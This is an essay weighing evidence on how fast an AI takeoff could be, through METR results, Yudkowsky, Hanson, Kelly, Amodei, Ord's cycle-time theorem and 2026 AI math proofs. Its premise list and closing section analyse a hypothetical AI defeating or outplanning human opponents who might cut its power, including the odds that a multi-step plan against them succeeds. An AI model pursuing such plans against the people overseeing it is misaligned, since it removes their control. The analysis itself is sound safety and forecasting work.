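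This is strong evidence that AI can take over much of the thinking in the ten-day project, especially the four days of coding. There is less evidence that it can choose which experiments to run. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If their judgement of research ideas is similarly weak, they may use scarce compute on experiments a good scientist would skip.

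AI may also perform worse inside companies than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates have typically been too high. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

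The two statements are compatible because a lab uses compute both to find better algorithms and to train the models it releases. Suppose a lab spends 90% of its compute on experiments, discovers an algorithm that makes training ten times as efficient, and uses the remaining 10% to train a model. Someone analyzing the finished model would attribute most of its improvement to the algorithm, but the lab might not have found that algorithm with half as many experiments.

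"Algorithmic progress" can also include a lot of information gathering. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of publicly known methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Some of the gain from data came from better ways to filter it, which somebody had to think of and test, and some came from collecting more of the web. The experiment may understate the value of the newer methods, because some of them work best in much larger models.

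Neither Kinniment and colleagues nor Kaplan measured how much faster a lab would find better algorithms if its AI researchers did twice as much thinking with the same compute for experiments. A limit on research compute would provide some related evidence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend at most 15% of their compute on making AI more capable, and roughly estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. But AI researchers need chips both to think and to run experiments, so a slowdown under the cap would not by itself show whether thinking or experiments had been limiting their progress.

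## What does the evidence imply for how fast an AI takeoff could be?

The case for a fast takeoff goes back to an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as an open question about returns. When an AI uses its abilities to improve itself, how much extra ability does it get back? With Yudkowsky's discussion of speed added, the argument runs as follows:

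1. Companies will build AI that does AI research at least as well as the best human researchers.
2. That AI will think much faster than people, and companies will run many copies of it.
3. **Thinking faster or longer will keep paying.** Extra thought will go on producing large improvements, without long waits for new facts.
4. Each improved AI will do the next round of research and finish it sooner.
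5. AI will therefore go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or less, and could use its lead to transform science and the economy or to defeat anyone who opposes it.

Evidence about thinking time mainly bears on premise 3, which could hold for AI research and fail for medicine.

Yudkowsky suggests that the time it takes to build new instruments and tools could slow a self-improving AI, just as delayed neutrons slowed the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew. But about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, and the reaction would have died out without them. Because it depended on these late neutrons, the reaction took two minutes to double. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, it would have doubled every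 tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

How much waiting there is depends on the field. In Yudkowsky's examples, mathematicians are limited by how fast they think, while particle physicists and astronomers wait for accelerators and telescopes. He also points out that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that the need for rest limits their researchers more than access to equipment does. Even if that is true at human speed, a lab that uses its equipment eight hours a day can only triple its output before the equipment is running around the clock.

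Yudkowsky accepts that a fast AI might spend much of its time waiting, but compares it to a civilization "trapped in a box with slow Internet access". An AI that thought 1,000 times faster than people would have almost three years to think while it waited a day for a delivery. It could use those years to study existing data and look for faster ways to act. Premise 3 is about how much it would gain from doing so.

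### Why more thought may not be enough

In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on the blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears in 2045 and argues that "not much" would happen the next day. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks that people who expect an instant transformation confuse intelligence with work. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and simulations don't avoid the wait because researchers have to check them against real cells. Physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

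Kelly doesn't estimate how many experiments a much better scientist would need. He also accepts that AI will speed up discovery, and hopes the speedup will be significant. His argument works well against a transformation within days, but not against one within five years.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in a 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that privately uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real example he knew of was a team led by the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968, his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools never made the team radically more productive, even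 at improving the tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

Hanson doubts that a few more brilliant ideas would have changed this. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Many of these insights depend on information that a designer can't get by thinking. For example, a designer may learn that a button is in the wrong place only when people fail to find it. AI researchers would be the main users of their own research software, so they could find many such faults themselves. They would have less of an advantage when designing products for people.

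Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's tools fed back too weakly into the team's abilities. Better software did not improve anyone's brain, whereas an AI could improve the system that does its thinking. Hanson also expects fast change. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson has predicted that AI could make the world economy double in between a month and a year, compared with about 23 years at 3% annual growth. The two disagree mostly about whether one project could race ahead of everyone else.

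Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects large gains from AI but takes the obstacles seriously. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks how much additional intelligence would help, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence." An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and more intelligence might similarly help little when something else is in short supply. The possible limits he lists are the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He thinks AI could find ways around many of these in the long run, for instance by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment.

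For biology, Amodei guesses that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would be 100 times the normal speed, but ten years leaves time for many rounds of experiments that build on each other, while one year may leave time for only one or two. These are all guesses, and Amodei's company stands to profit if people believe the optimistic ones.

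### Very fast growth without infinite growth

The need to wait also limits how ability can grow. Many mathematical models of takeoff treat improvement as continuous. In such a model, if returns are high enough, the AI's ability becomes infinite at a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that improvement comes in cycles, because a new AI must be finished before it can help design its successor. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can finish by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability can become enormous but not infinite.

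Ability can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many improvement cycles finish before then. The cycles must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. Ord proves that making each improvement bigger cannot compensate for cycles that shrink too slowly.

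Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and their speed becomes infinite after four years in total. The table shows how many times faster they become if there is also a minimum time for each doubling.

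| Years since the start | No minimum | Minimum of 3 months | Minimum of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | | 512 | 16 |
| 6 | | 8,192 | 32 |

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects ability to become infinite, so the theorem does not rule out a fast takeoff. But it shows how much depends on the minimum cycle time, which Ord suggests AI companies might have to report. Cycles now range from seconds, for rewriting the software around a model, to decades, for replacing today's chip-making technology. He expects the shortest cycles to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, because it would bring a decade of AI progress every year.

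Ord also warns against reading too much into a rising curve. Growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, as it would be if an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on. Even an AI with an infinite time horizon, meaning one that never failed at the kinds of tasks in METR's tests, might lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

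### Problems that needed only thought

Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, and in 2026 AI settled several of their most famous problems. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reports that the model used tools from algebraic number theory that had been standard for decades, though mathematicians had thought it far-fetched to apply them to this problem. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood says that very similar ideas were already in the literature and that the model had not credited them.

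In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company said it had begun the effort only a week earlier. But the proof built on years of human work, and its relationship to other mathematicians' unpublished research is disputed, so a week understates the thinking involved.

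On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checked code. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that an attempt at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages. Romero adds that the code has passed several independent checks, so mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why.

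All these answers followed from axioms that mathematicians already accepted. The Riemann hypothesis stayed open for 167 years, although nobody needed a new observation to settle it. So when good scientists fail to solve a problem for decades, that alone is weak evidence that they lack data.

These results strongly support premise 3 for problems that need only reasoning, but they don't show how quickly returns to thinking diminish. To measure that, researchers would have to give a model different amounts of computation on the same problems and count both its failures and its successes. Mathematics also has unusually fast feedback. A proof checker can reject a faulty step almost immediately, while a biologist may wait a week for cells to grow.

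A proof also can't supply facts about the physical world. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as perfectly smooth, but real fluids consist of molecules, as Quanta Magazine points out. Someone who knows the proof still needs measurements to predict tomorrow's weather.

### Can an AI get around missing information?

Some believers in a fast takeoff answer the objection that thinking can't supply missing facts by arguing that many copies of an AI could gather those facts at the same time. *Think Twice* (2013), a response to Kelly, points to robotic systems that already run large numbers of chemical and biological tests in parallel. If 1,000 drug candidates each need a month of testing, 1,000 laboratories can finish in a month. But a series of ten month-long experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, takes ten months however many laboratories there are. Amodei thinks many,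 perhaps most, major discoveries in biology don't depend on each other, which would make parallel work very valuable.

Much useful information is also already on record, but nobody has found it or seen what it means. *Think Twice* notes that ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for hot-air balloons, which first flew in 1783. Amodei's example is CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This example exaggerates how much of the delay was due to too little thinking, because no experiment showed that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses until 2007. Still, AI forecasters regularly miss published facts that would improve their predictions, so there is probably a lot to gain from searching existing records, though the gain is limited to what they contain.

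A better reasoner could also learn more from each experiment. Suppose one of 1,024 chemicals is contaminating a product, and a test can show whether any chosen mixture contains it. Testing the chemicals one by one would take about 512 tests on average, but testing half the remaining chemicals each time takes only ten. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't guarantee an answer in fewer than ten, because each yes-or-no result provides at most one bit of information. Real experiments are rarely this simple, and METR's tests gave little sign that AI is good at designing them.

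Finally, an AI can sometimes change its situation so that a prediction matters less. A farmer who can't forecast next month's rain can install irrigation. An AI that couldn't predict when a supplier would deliver might buy from several suppliers or build its own factory. This works well when the actor has enough control over its situation. But irrigation and factories take time and money to build, and other people may resist what the AI is trying to do.

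### Faster AI research

The information AI researchers lack is mostly the results of experiments they haven't run. A lab can produce these results itself, often within hours, so we can learn little about this case from forecasting, where people have to wait for outside events. Chess programs are a better comparison because they can also test their ideas right away. They keep improving with more thinking time, though each doubling of it tends to help less. The recent acceleration at Anthropic is more direct evidence.

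Premise 3 has more support for this outcome than for the other two. AI research could plausibly go several times faster than it did before AI began to contribute. It is much less clear whether it would keep accelerating, because estimates of how well thinking can replace experiments conflict.

Ord's analysis suggests watching the length of training runs. If AI cut the time between generations of models from six months to one, and each generation brought the same improvement as before, a company would make three years of progress in six months. To shorten that gap further, to one day, it would have to stop relying on long training runs or make them extremely short.

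### Faster science and economic growth

In most sciences, nobody has yet observed the facts that would settle the open questions, and many of those facts come only from slow physical processes. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Amodei counts nine months for the approval of the mRNA vaccines and thinks it could have taken about two months. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved at most two days, though it might have saved far more time in the decades of earlier research that made the design possible.

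AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a partial test of Yudkowsky's views. In his fast takeoff scenario, an AI solves the problem of predicting protein shapes, orders custom proteins from laboratories that can deliver in 72 hours, and uses them to build molecular factories. AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem, but this has not led to molecular factories. Yudkowsky was imagining a far more capable AI, which could also have designed the factories, so he may still be right. AlphaFold also learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, so it is good evidence that AI can get more out of existing data, but not that AI can do without experiments.

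People have sped up science before. *Think Twice* suggests that innovation during the Second World War was three to four times as fast as in a similar period before it, though this is an intuitive estimate. Money and construction mattered as well as thought. For example, most of the Manhattan Project's budget went on building plants and producing material for the bombs.

The economy could also grow very fast without premise 3. Hanson's prediction comes from a model in which companies can turn computers into skilled workers. Such an economy grows mainly by adding workers, even if none of them thinks any better or longer than a person does today. Its growth rate would depend heavily on how quickly companies could build chips, power stations and robots.

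Amodei's estimate of roughly tenfold faster progress in biology seems a reasonable guess, but no experiment has tested anything like it. Fields closer to mathematics could speed up much more, while those that depend on a new collider or a 20-year study of ageing could speed up much less until someone finds a substitute.

### Outplanning human opponents

Someone planning against human opponents doesn't know what those opponents know, intend or will decide next week. Some of these facts are secret and others don't exist yet. Attempts to predict individual lives and viral posts have done poorly, which suggests that a long, detailed forecast of people's behaviour would often be wrong, even after a great deal of thought.

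A planner only needs to choose better than its opponent, which doesn't require predicting everything. The most relevant evidence comes from games such as Fog of War chess, where extra thinking time kept helping even though much of the board was hidden. An AI that thinks faster could also change its plans several times in the time a government takes to arrange a meeting. Speed can therefore be an advantage over people even when it hardly improves forecasts.

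The advantage is probably smaller outside games, because in most real situations nobody knows all the possible moves and the sides rarely start equal. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game. For example, a perfect chess player who starts without a queen can lose to a strong human. An AI might be at a similar disadvantage because its opponents might control its electricity supply.

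A 1999 chess match shows how hard it can be to separate better thinking from better information. Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people, who discussed their moves online and chose them by vote. Yudkowsky first took this as evidence that people combine their thinking inefficiently. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, which substantially weakens that evidence.

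Plans with many steps also depend heavily on feedback. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each of which depends on how people react, and an AI has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The plan then has an 11% chance of working. If more thought raises the chance for each step to 90%, the plan has a 35% chance. If the AI can also notice when a step fails and try once more, with the same chance of success, the plan has a 90% chance. The second attempts help more than the extra thought, but they take time, and each failure may warn the AI's opponents.
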